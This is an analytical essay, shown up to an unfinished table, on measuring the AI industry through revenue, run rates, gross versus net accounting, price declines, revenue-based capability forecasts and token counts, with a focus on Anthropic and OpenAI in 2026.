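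By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was growing more slowly, and the gap between its run rate and its annualised revenue had narrowed. It recognised $16.956 billion in the quarter, or $67.8 billion at an annual rate. Ehsan calculates a run rate of about $71 billion for 30 September, which is 5% higher, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* attributes the same figure to the company.

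Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion at the end of July, about $71 billion at the end of September and about $81 billion on 31 October. It rose by about 9% in the first two months and 14% in the third. October may have been the start of faster growth or just a busy month, and Anthropic expects run-rate growth to slow, possibly sharply. National Law Review objected that investors would see an October run rate next to accounts that ended in September. The objection was fair, because the run rate had risen by about $10 billion since the accounts closed.

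### Gross and net reporting

Many firms buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, using a cloud account that they already have. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Suppose a customer spends $100 and the cloud company keeps $16, about the share that Anthropic's partners took in 2025. The AI company's revenue depends on how it counts the sale:

| Method | Revenue from the sale | Fee shown as a cost | Money the AI company keeps |
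|---|---|---|---|
| Gross reporting | $100 | $16 | $84 |
| Net reporting | $84 | $0 | $84 |
| Run rate that leaves out partner sales | $0 | $0 | $84 |

Gross and net reporting lead to the same profit. Under American accounting rules, the choice between them depends on who controls the service before the customer receives it. The company that controls it is the "principal" and books the full price, while an "agent" arranges the sale for someone else and books only its commission. Anthropic considers itself the principal because it sets the prices and delivers the service. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic books the full sale and records the partner's fee as a marketing cost. OpenAI has told its investors and employees that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic answered that it follows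 established accounting practices.

Anthropic's reasoning fits the rule, but the difference between gross and net reporting has become large. In 2025, 47% of its sales, or about $2.16 billion, went through Amazon and Google, and it paid them about $351 million in fees. Net reporting, which subtracts those fees, would have lowered its revenue for the year by 8%, to about $4.23 billion.

The fees grew much faster than the sales in the first half of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that fees to channel partners, a group that includes the cloud companies, were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier. Subtracting that amount would lower the half-year's revenue of $16.3 billion by about 17%. OpenAI's "billions" was therefore an exaggeration for 2025 but roughly right for 2026, although some of the fees may have gone to partners other than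 resellers. The cloud companies' share of Anthropic's revenue was 48%, hardly more than in 2025, so partners seem to have taken a much larger cut of each sale, which gross revenue doesn't reflect.

Gross reporting also means that adding up the whole industry's revenue counts some spending twice. In the $100 example, the AI company reports $100 and the cloud company reports its $16 fee, so the total is $116 for $100 of spending.

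### The correction to OpenAI's revenue

In late September 2026 several news organisations, including Reuters, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $70 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times reported, based on documents that OpenAI had shared with investors, that the figure was near $50 billion at the end of September (Reuters, *OpenAI’s annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled*). Reuters couldn't independently verify the new figure.

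Investors had apparently reached the higher number as follows:

1. They wanted to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, which includes sales through cloud partners in its annualised revenue. OpenAI leaves them out.
2. They tried to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue to match Anthropic's method. According to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, this led to an estimate of $40 billion for August.
3. OpenAI then told investors that its revenue had grown by 70%, as Business Today reported.
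4. Investors applied this growth to their own estimate. Since 40 × 1.7 = 68, they arrived at almost $70 billion.

Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* calls this comparison incorrect. Hürriyet Daily News relays a more favourable account that a person familiar with the matter gave CNBC. The person said the $68 billion figure CNBC had reported counted gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships, to make the comparison with Anthropic easier.

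If OpenAI's own figure grew by 70% to reach $50 billion, it started at about $29 billion, which is $11 billion less than the investors' $40 billion estimate for August. The difference could be partner sales. If those also grew by 70%, $68 billion was a reasonable gross figure, and the only mistake was not labeling it as gross. But the press accounts don't say when the 70% growth began. If it began before August, the $40 billion already included some of it, and investors counted that part twice.

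OpenAI's third-quarter results make double counting look quite likely. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* relies on one unnamed person for its figures, which OpenAI shared with investors on a November call. Revenue of $10 billion in a quarter is $40 billion a year, so OpenAI's annualized revenue may have been about $40 billion in mid-August without any grossing up. It would then have needed to grow only 25% to reach $50 billion by the end of September.

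This check is rough because OpenAI's run rate can leave out money that its quarterly revenue includes. In June 2025 its run rate of $10 billion excluded licensing revenue from Microsoft and large one-time deals, according to The Tech Portal's *OpenAI doubles annual revenue to $10Bn from $5.5Bn in December 2024* (2025). OpenAI's audited accounts might resolve this, but the company has postponed its listing until 2027.

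Shares in Nvidia, Oracle and other AI-related companies fell on the day of the Financial Times report. Investors had learned that OpenAI's business was smaller than they thought, or that they had been comparing it with Anthropic's on the wrong basis, not that OpenAI had lost $20 billion of business.

Cloud sales also complicate a comparison of the two companies' recognised revenue. Anthropic's $16.956 billion for the third quarter is about 70% more than OpenAI's reported $10 billion. If cloud sales and partner fees took the same shares of Anthropic's revenue as in the first half of the year, other ways of counting would give quite different results:

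| Treatment of Anthropic's cloud sales | Anthropic's third-quarter revenue |
|---|---|
| Gross, as filed | $17.0 billion |
| After partner fees | about $14 billion |
| Without cloud sales | about $9 billion |

The last figure would put OpenAI slightly ahead, but it is probably unfair to Anthropic, because OpenAI's $10 billion may include payments from Microsoft for sales of OpenAI's models. The middle figure is the more sensible comparison, and it leaves Anthropic well ahead. Growth rates are easier to compare if each company counted both quarters the same way. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the second quarter, and OpenAI's rose nearly 50%.

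### What Anthropic's filing adds

The first public version of Anthropic's registration statement, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dates from 26 October. It left out third-quarter revenue, which Anthropic added a week later. Anthropic published its last preliminary prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 17 November and listed its shares two days later. The shares sold for $83 in the offering and opened at $111.50 on the Nasdaq, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

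The listing makes Anthropic's revenue a better outcome measure, because the company now has to publish accounts regularly and can't choose when to report.

The filing reports usage fees and subscriptions separately. In 2025, usage fees brought in about $3.8 billion and subscriptions $789 million. In the first nine months of 2026, they brought in $26.3 billion and $6.9 billion, so usage fees made up 79% of the total. Subscribers pay for the whole month even if they don't use Claude for a week, while usage fees stop when the customer stops using it. Usage revenue therefore tracks customers' use of Claude more closely than subscription revenue does, but it is also less secure.

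According to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, five customers made up roughly 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the nine months to September. Anthropic doesn't name these customers, which together brought in about $8 billion. Many of its customers could reduce or cancel their spending at any time. No single customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue over those nine months, while two had accounted for 12% each in 2025.

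Large customers can leave for reasons other than model quality. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. If one of Anthropic's five largest customers did the same, its revenue could fall by several per cent without any change in what Claude can do.

Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion by the end of September. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* suggests that these customers probably include rival AI developers who train their own models on Claude's answers. The customers paid, so the money counts as revenue, but Anthropic would lose it by enforcing its terms. Some of it also reflects demand for training data more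 than for Claude's work.

### When investors are also suppliers and resellers

Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, compete with it, rent it computers and sell Claude to their own customers. By the time of the filing, Amazon had invested about $18 billion, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through 2036. Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold another $26 billion of shares to business partners. The Tech Portal lists them as AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, nearly all of which make chips or rent out computing power. Critics call such deals circular because Anthropic pays the same companies that invest in it.

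Circular deals can inflate revenue, but it matters whose revenue is in question. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on the cloud company's computers. What happens next could take several forms:

- The developer uses the computers to serve outside customers, who pay it $12 billion. This is ordinary trade. The cloud company helped to finance its own customer, much as a tractor maker does when it lends farmers the price of a tractor.
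- The developer trains a model that nobody wants. The cloud company has still reported $10 billion of revenue, but all it received for its computing was a stake in a failed business. The developer's own revenue is zero, so the deal hasn't inflated it.
- The cloud company also buys $10 billion of AI subscriptions that its staff hardly use. Both companies now report $10 billion of revenue, although no outside customer has paid anything.

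Investment money that Anthropic spends on Amazon's computers can therefore inflate Amazon's cloud revenue, but it doesn't add to Anthropic's. Ehsan writes that it is hard to tell how much of Amazon's and Google's cloud demand would exist without the investments. When an insurance company buys Claude through Amazon's platform, Amazon's fee affects how much revenue to count, but the sale isn't circular, because the money comes from the insurer.

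Anthropic's revenue would be inflated if its investors bought Claude mainly to support the value of their shares. Anthropic describes the cloud companies as customers as well as investors and suppliers, but it doesn't name its five largest customers, so outsiders can't calculate how much its investors buy for their own use. There is no public evidence of sham purchases. A few investors would also find it hard to fake such broad demand, because 74% of revenue in the year to September came from more than 11,900 customers that each accounted for at least $100,000.

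Anthropic's accounts also show that it depended less on investors' money in 2026 than in 2025. In the first nine months of 2025 it spent $4.4 billion on computing and infrastructure and took in only $2.5 billion, so investors had to cover part of the cost. In the same months of 2026 it spent $18.8 billion and took in $33.2 billion, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. The claim that investors' money was simply going in a circle is therefore much weaker for 2026 than for 2025.

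The concern that suppliers are financing their own revenue could become stronger again. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The $26 billion from business partners would cover more than a third of that year's commitments. Anthropic could also borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom, according to NDTV Profit. These are ordinary ways to pay for expansion if Anthropic's sales keep growing, but if sales stall, its suppliers will have reported revenue that they financed themselves.

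### Revenue that people or older software earned

A company can report its revenue correctly and still mislead people about how it earned the money. Nate, an American start-up, offered a shopping app that was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any website. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with defrauding investors, from whom he had raised more than $40 million. They alleged that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the orders by hand. The SEC also brought a civil case.

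If the allegations are true, the problem wouldn't have shown up in Nate's orders or fees, because customers received what they had bought. It would have been clearer from Nate's costs, since each extra order takes another few minutes of a worker's paid time, whereas software can usually handle one for very little. Waymo's driverless cars also get some human help, so such help alone doesn't prove deception. The ‌important questions are how much of the work people do and whether the company admits it.

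In March 2024, the SEC had already penalised two investment advisers for false claims about AI. According to the SEC, Delphia had falsely claimed to use its clients' data in AI that helped choose investments. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, and neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. The SEC didn't accuse either firm of inventing revenue, but an analyst adding up the revenue of AI financial advisers would have had to rely on the firms' statements about their technology.

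Confusion about AI revenue probably comes less from fraud than from companies honestly labelling revenue in different ways. Suppose a company with 10 million subscribers to its office software adds an AI assistant and raises the monthly price from $30 to $33. If it counts only the increase, its AI revenue is $360 million a year. If it counts the whole subscription, the figure is almost $4 billion. Both figures include money from subscribers who never open the assistant. Accounting rules determine the company's total revenue but don't define "AI revenue", so the company can choose either figure.

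Large companies count their AI business in different ways. In January 2025, Microsoft announced that its AI business had passed a run rate of $13 billion, but its regular accounts don't report that business separately. In the same month, IBM reported a cumulative generative AI "book of business" of more than $5 billion, which combines software sales with the value of signed consulting contracts. That total isn't revenue for any one period, and people will do much of the consulting.

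Analysts sometimes use cloud revenue instead, which is well defined but too broad. Ehsan reports that Amazon's cloud revenue rose by 39% to $45.98 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that Google's grew by 103%. Both totals include storage, databases and other services that predate the AI boom. Amazon doesn't say how much of its total came from Anthropic.

Reported AI revenue can also be too low. For example, a company that uses AI to choose which advertisements people see records any extra income as advertising revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic largely avoid these labelling problems because nearly everything they sell depends on their models.

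## What revenue growth says about AI capability

The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is a fairly good measure of what people will pay for AI. It is harder to justify treating revenue growth as evidence of how fast AI is improving, as some researchers do, because sales and model quality can each rise without the other.

### Epoch's case for watching revenue

Josh You and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI argue in *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic deserves more attention than any other figure in AI. They combine the two companies' revenue so that a customer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic doesn't count as growth. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year, but OpenAI and Anthropic are growing much faster than that. The Decoder reports that the two companies earn 89% of the combined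 revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups.

The first four rows below use You and Bye's run rates. The last row gives the figures for the end of September 2026, about $71 billion for Anthropic and a reported $50 billion for OpenAI.

| Period | Combined run rate at start and end | Growth | The same pace over a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3.1x | 3.1x |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.7x | 4.7x |
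| January–March 2026 | $30 billion to $55 billion | 1.8x | about 11x |
| April–July 2026 | $55 billion to $105 billion | 1.9x | about 7x |
| August–September 2026 | $105 billion to $121 billion | 1.15x | about 2.3x |

Combined revenue grew 3.5-fold from the start of the year to August, a pace You and Bye put at 7.5x a year. They had expected growth to slow as the companies got bigger, and call the acceleration "simply astonishing". They also note that growth may already have been slowing within 2026, but warn against taking the dates and figures too literally.

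That warning applies to the last row. OpenAI's $40 billion for August may have included partner sales, which its September figure excluded. If so, and if its own revenue was nearer $29 billion, the combined total rose from $94 billion to $121 billion, a pace of about 4.5x a year instead of 2.3x. Recognised revenue is steadier, and it rose by nearly half at both companies in the third quarter, a pace of about 4.8x a year. Growth in the third quarter was therefore slower than in the first half of the year, but probably about as fast as in 2025, and from a much larger base.

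You and Bye care about the level of revenue as well as its growth. Customers pay almost $10 billion a month for these models, which is strong evidence that people find them useful. That money pays for more computing power, which helps build better models, which bring in more money. But they accept that revenue would keep growing for a while even if the models stopped improving. If combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027, they expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually, even if capabilities freeze at that point. Revenue growth over a year or two therefore isn't proof that the models improved during that time.

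### Progress, diffusion and stacked S-curves

Revenue can grow because new models do things that customers will pay for, or because more customers adopt existing models. Both have played a large part, according to You and Bye. The difference matters for forecasts because adoption usually slows after a few years, once most of the likely customers have bought the product.

Diffusion typically follows an S-curve. A simple version gives sales R at time t as

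R = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the most the product will ever earn in a year, r is the speed of adoption, and m is the time at which sales reach half of K. Sales grow by a nearly constant percentage at first and flatten out as they approach K. If a new capability then opens another market, a second S-curve starts on top of the first. You and Bye point out that long periods of growth are often just a series of these stacked curves.

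In an invented example, an AI company sells a chatbot that can earn at most $10 billion a year and a coding agent that can earn at most $100 billion. Both spread at the same speed (r = 3 per year), with the coding agent two years behind.

| End of year | Chatbot | Coding agent | Total | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.5 billion | $0.0 billion | $0.5 billion | |
| 1 | $5.0 billion | $0.2 billion | $5.2 billion | 10.8x |
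| 2 | $9.5 billion | $4.7 billion | $14.3 billion | 2.7x |
| 3 | $10.0 billion | $50.0 billion | $60.0 billion | 4.2x |
| 4 | $10.0 billion | $95.3 billion | $105.3 billion | 1.8x |
| 5 | $10.0 billion | $99.8 billion | $109.8 billion | 1.04x |

Growth speeds up in year 3 but has almost stopped by year 5. If the company also has an AI office worker that can earn up to $1 trillion, another two years behind the coding agent, revenue instead grows 2.4x in year 4 and 4x in year 5. But at the end of year 3, the office worker brings in only $2.5 billion of the company's $62 billion in revenue. An investor who saw only the totals then would have almost no way to tell whether growth would continue or nearly stop.

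OpenAI's early revenue grew much like the first two years of the table. It was reportedly $28 million in 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised it to an annualised $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to about threefold in 2024. You and Bye suggest that the acceleration of 2026 may be a second growth curve, which began when coding agents became good enough, around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. In that case growth could slow within months unless AI soon crosses another threshold, such as carrying out large projects or automating office work outside programming.

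You and Bye also extend the trend until it reaches the size of the world economy, an exercise they themselves call very naive. If revenue R grows by a factor g every year, the time it takes to reach the size W of the world economy is

years = ln(W / R) / ln g

If revenue starts at $105 billion and triples each year, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly world GDP, in 6.2 years. At 2025's growth rate it would take 4.4 years, and if revenue only doubled each year, about 10. From this, You and Bye argue that within about six years either growth will slow or AI will have reshaped the whole economy. They don't offer the calculation as a forecast, and the comparison is loose, partly because GDP counts value added instead of sales.

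They also describe how growth normally slows as a company matures, from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50% a year, and finally to 20% or 30%. If each of the first three stages lasts one year and growth then stays at 25%, combined revenue reaches about $1.8 trillion after six years, less than 2% of today's world economy. Both paths start with a year in which revenue triples, so another year of tripling would rule out an immediate slowdown but give little evidence of whether AI will be a very successful industry or one that takes over the economy.

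### Price, quantity and computing power

Revenue is the price of AI work multiplied by the quantity sold, and the price has been falling fast. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each benchmark, Epoch worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates.

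Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on the hardest version for about 30 cents per question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, notes that less than 18 months later OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about $0.0004 per question, a decline he puts at roughly 725-fold. That is more than 80-fold a year, which is unusually fast even compared with Epoch's own estimate.

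When prices fall this much, revenue growth can greatly understate progress. If the price of work of the same quality falls 13-fold and customers spend the same amount as last year, they get 13 times as much work, but the developer's revenue doesn't grow at all. To raise its revenue 4.7-fold at the lower price, the developer would have to sell about 61 times as much work (4.7 × 13).

Many customers don't keep buying work of the same quality. A software firm that always uses the best model may pay about as much per task as it did a year ago but give the model harder tasks. Its spending also doesn't reflect this progress, which here is in the quality of the work rather than the amount. The figure of 61 is therefore not an estimate of how much more work AI did in 2025.

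Some of the price fall may also come from shrinking profit margins. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the price of a new level of performance falls by about 66% a quarter at first, and by 32% a quarter after two years. That is equivalent to a yearly fall of about 75-fold at first and less than 5-fold later. One explanation from Epoch's researchers is that a developer can charge a premium until competitors offer the same capability. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* concludes that customers have little reason to stay loyal if a better and cheaper service is always a few months away, so even a clear technical lead may not earn large profits for long.

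Other estimates of the price fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a separate study of what it costs to run models at a given performance level, cites one estimate of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level, and another of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on a harder one. All of these rely on benchmarks, so developers who tune their models to popular tests make the price seem to fall faster than it does for real work. Epoch's researchers don't think tuning can explain the whole fall, and I see no reason to doubt them. Even if the price fell only 3.2-fold, revenue could stay flat while the amount of work done tripled.

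The quantity sold depends on what models can do and how many people use them, but it can't exceed what developers' computers can produce. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens, the small units in which developers meter AI use, was growing much faster than supply (*Our latest work*). When computers are fully booked, a better model can lead to longer queues, usage limits or higher prices without increasing the quantity sold. Revenue growth then depends largely on how fast companies can build data centres, and it understates how much customers want the product.

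Epoch AI's *Publications* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, which is close to the two companies' recent revenue growth. The match may be a coincidence, since the capacity figure covers the whole industry, but it is roughly what one would expect if computing power were the main limit on revenue.

Anthropic's accounts can be used to split its revenue growth roughly into growth in spending on computing and infrastructure and growth in revenue per dollar of that spending. Between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, revenue rose 13-fold and this spending rose 4.3-fold. Revenue per dollar spent therefore rose about threefold, from $0.58 to $1.77.

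More computing power explains part of the growth, but revenue per dollar spent on computing also tripled. Possible causes are better models that command higher prices, fuller use of the computers, and devoting a larger share of them to customers instead of training. The accounts don't separate these causes, and only the first is clearly a gain in capability.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Revenue can't keep growing faster than this spending unless revenue per dollar of computing keeps rising.

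### Revenue as a forecasting tool

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses revenue to help predict when AI will automate programming. Its milestone is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The revenue method works as follows:

1. The forecasters compare the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer with AI capability, which they can express on the ECI, Epoch's combined score from many benchmarks. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points.
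2. They guess how much revenue that company will have when it first builds an Automated Coder.
3. They work out which capability level corresponds to that revenue, and a separate model of AI progress estimates when AI will reach it.

The rule in the first step is

revenue growth = 10^(ECI gain / 15)

Because the model ties revenue to capability instead of the calendar, it predicts slower progress, and therefore slower revenue growth, if data-centre construction slows. A straight line through past revenue would miss that slowdown.

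The rule didn't fit 2025 very well. On Epoch AI's index, the record rose from 142.7 to 154.7 that year. A gain of 12 points implies revenue growth of 10^0.8, or about 6.3x. How far off this was depends on whose revenue is used:

| Revenue in 2025 | Start and end | Growth | ECI points per tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the rule | | 6.3x | 15 |
| OpenAI | about $5.5 billion to $21 billion | 3.8x | 21 |
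| OpenAI and Anthropic | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.7x | 18 |
| Anthropic | $1 billion to $9 billion | 9x | 13 |

The AI Futures Project uses the leading developer, which was OpenAI in 2025, so the correct comparison is 3.8x. The combined figure of 4.7x makes the rule look better than it was. OpenAI's figures here are the combined total minus Anthropic's.

In 2026 the rule erred in the other direction, predicting too little growth. The record index score had risen another 6.3 points by about August, when the forecasters put it at 161. By the rule, that implies 2.6x revenue growth, but the leading developer's revenue had grown about 3.1x, from OpenAI's $21 billion to Anthropic's $65 billion. A delay between capability and sales would explain both errors, because models released in late 2025, such as Opus 4.5, brought in most of their revenue in 2026.

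Over the whole period from the end of 2024, the rule implies growth of about 17x. The leader's revenue grew 12x and the combined revenue 16x. The close match with combined revenue is weak evidence for the rule, because the forecasters derived it from past revenue, and with several series to choose from, one is likely to fit.

The prediction is also sensitive to small errors in the index. Epoch's 90% interval for the record at the end of 2024 runs from 140.9 to 143.7, and across that interval alone, the prediction for 2025 ranges from 5.4x to 8.3x. Epoch also changed the index's statistical method in November 2026, so newer editions may give different scores for the same models.

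The forecasters use judgment in applying their rule. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year for several years, but they expect growth to slow and estimate that it is now 5x to 7x a year. With the index rising 15 points a year, revenue would grow tenfold for every 18 to 21 points, much closer to the 2025 results for OpenAI and the combined series. They also note that the rule omits profit margins and the share of computing power that goes to customers, and that the relationship might not be exponential even if those stayed fixed.

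Members of the project had stronger doubts about revenue earlier on. One argued that the forecast depends on the company, since OpenAI's revenue would give a different forecast from that of the chipmaker Nvidia. The same person thought a constant rate of revenue growth was a bad assumption, because start-ups usually slow down a lot as they grow. But the history of start-ups is no better as a guide, because none has ever grown to the size of the world economy, and a forecaster who relied on that history would conclude that AGI never arrives.

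Another participant in that discussion suggested the more useful test of whether AI companies still more than double their revenue each year once it reaches around $100 billion. Anthropic has come close to that level, with a run rate of $81 billion at the end of October 2026, nine times its run rate ten months earlier. This doesn't answer the earlier doubts about extrapolation, but it weakens the objection that start-ups always slow down.

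The AI Futures Project now combines the revenue method with two others. One is based on the length of coding tasks AI can complete, and the other, which gets the most weight, is based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. The forecasters found this agreement somewhat encouraging, but they concede that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed.

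### Where revenue and capability come apart

Readers who commented on the AI Futures Project's forecast criticized the revenue method for opposite reasons. One wrote that competition could keep revenue low however capable the models become, while another wrote that adoption and generous financing could raise revenue even if capability didn't improve.

China is the clearest example of low revenue alongside high capability. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) puts the combined annual AI revenue of Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax at about $11 billion, compared with $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet the best Chinese models trail by only about seven months on the ECI, according to the AI Futures Project. Most leading Chinese developers release open models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026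 Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models at four months, and in October its *Leading AI companies* gave six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

The gaps in revenue and capability are easier to compare in months. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue grew at a steady rate in 2025, they passed a combined $11 billion in about May of that year. The Chinese firms were therefore about 16 months behind in revenue in September 2026, at least twice their lag in capability. The tenfold rule also fails here. Under that rule, a lag of four to seven months, at 15 ECI points a year, should reduce revenue by a factor of two to four. But Anthropic earns about 16 times as much as ByteDance, the Chinese leader, which earns $4 billion.

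Open models explain much of the difference, because their developers have to compete with other companies selling the same model. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, by the journalist Zhang (张), describes how Zhipu lost sales of its GLM 5.3 Flash on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between companies that host AI models. On 26 August 2026, Zhipu released the model openly and put it on sale at half price. Twelve competitors were selling it a day later, and 26 were by 15 September, eight of them at a lower price than Zhipu. Over 20 days, total use of the model rose by 17%, while the amount that customers bought from Zhipu fell by 70%. DeepSeek gets only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

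Chinese firms also charge less. Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026) cites estimates of $0.04 to $0.50 per task for Chinese models and $2 to $4 for Claude. These firms have less money for development, too. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) puts China's AI investment at 15% to 20% of the American level.

The best defence of revenue as a measure of capability is that benchmarks may mismeasure the gap between models. Customers who pay $2 for a task that a Chinese model would attempt for 50 cents presumably think they get something for the extra money. That could be reliability on long tasks, which tests capture poorly, but it could also be trust in the supplier or a contract with an American cloud company. Tabarrok adds that the leading developers' own models are becoming cheaper at any given level of performance, so open models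 threaten them less than a simple price comparison suggests. Quality probably explains some of the revenue gap, but it can't explain why Zhipu sold less of GLM 5.3 Flash as more people used it, since the model was the same whoever sold it.

The figures also overstate the gap somewhat, because ByteDance's and Alibaba's numbers mostly cover sales of model access and leave out other AI business. Zhipu's annualised revenue grew about 20-fold between January and August. If Chinese revenue catches up without a matching gain in capability, that will be further evidence that revenue and capability can change independently.

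Revenue also doesn't reflect models that a company hasn't released. Anthropic began to use Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and released it on 7 April, according to the AI Futures Project. For six weeks it could help Anthropic's staff but brought in no money from customers. Internal use of released models doesn't produce sales either. Epoch found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. If AI speeds up AI research, much of the effect could appear inside these companies well before it affects their sales.

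A six-week delay matters little to anyone who follows revenue from year to year, because at the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year it amounts to less than 2 points. Outsiders can't run benchmarks on a secret model either, although its developer can publish scores before selling it. The delay would become a serious problem if a company kept its best model for its own research for a year, because revenue would then not reflect an advance about as large as the rise in the record ECI score over all of 2025.

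Finally, a developer's revenue measures what customers spend on AI rather than what they gain from it. If a bank pays $5 million for AI, the developer's revenue is $5 million whether the bank saves $20 million or nothing. The amount AI adds to customers' profits would be a better measure of its usefulness, but to calculate it, a firm would have to work out what its profits would have been without AI.

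However, customers who gain nothing from a product should eventually cancel, so revenue that lasts is good evidence that customers think the product is worth its price. This evidence is weaker while revenue is growing 4.8x a year. At that rate, nearly four fifths of current spending was added in the past year, and many of the customers behind it haven't yet had to justify it in an annual budget.

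## Tokens, users and AI-written code as measures of use

Companies also report measures of AI use that don't depend on its price. The three most common are the number of tokens models process, the number of people who use a product each week or month, and the share of a company's code that AI writes. All three have risen steeply, but none measures how much work gets finished.

### Tokens processed

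By OpenAI's estimate, a token is about four characters of text. Models process tokens when they read a request and when they write an answer, and Google adds these up across all its products. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) gives the totals for each May, and Google's *Q3 earnings call* gives the two in between:

| Announced | Tokens per month |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion |
| May 2025 | about 480 trillion |
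| July 2025 | 980 trillion |
| October 2025 | over 1,300 trillion |
| May 2026 | over 3,200 trillion |

The total grew about 50-fold in the first year and 7-fold in the second. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *AI's metrics question*, compares such charts to reports of internet bandwidth in 1996, which showed that something was growing but not what. The total may rise because there are more users or because each user makes more requests. Agents and video generation also need far more tokens per request than a short chatbot answer, while more efficient models lower the total.

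Some of the tokens go to people who never asked for AI. Google puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above ordinary search results, and each summary uses tokens whether or not anyone reads it. A rough calculation suggests that Google's own products account for most of the total. In May 2026 its model APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software uses its models, processed roughly 19 billion tokens a minute, or about 850 trillion in the month. That is about a quarter of the 3,200 trillion total, if Google counts tokens the same way in both figures. The APIs' share was also about a quarter in autumn 2025, according to Google's figures, although Evans attributes most token generation to business use of APIs.

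The API count is better evidence of demand, because businesses choose to build on these models and generally pay for what they use. It rose from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion a year later, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). But the count also partly reflects how fast Google can add computers. Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that supply was still limited.

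The Decoder argues that Google's total mostly reflects computing effort. Agents show why effort and use can diverge. An agent sends the model a task, and the model chooses a step, such as opening a file. The result joins the text that the model reads before it chooses the next step. If every step adds m tokens and the model rereads everything each time, a task with n steps requires it to read

m × (1 + 2 + … + n) = m × n(n + 1) / 2

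tokens. At 2,000 tokens a step, 10 steps take 110,000 tokens and 20 steps take 420,000, so twice as many steps need almost four times as many tokens. Developers can store earlier text to make rereading cheaper, and whoever publishes a total has to decide whether stored tokens count.

Models can also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In an invented example, a firm uses AI to fix faults in its software:

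| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
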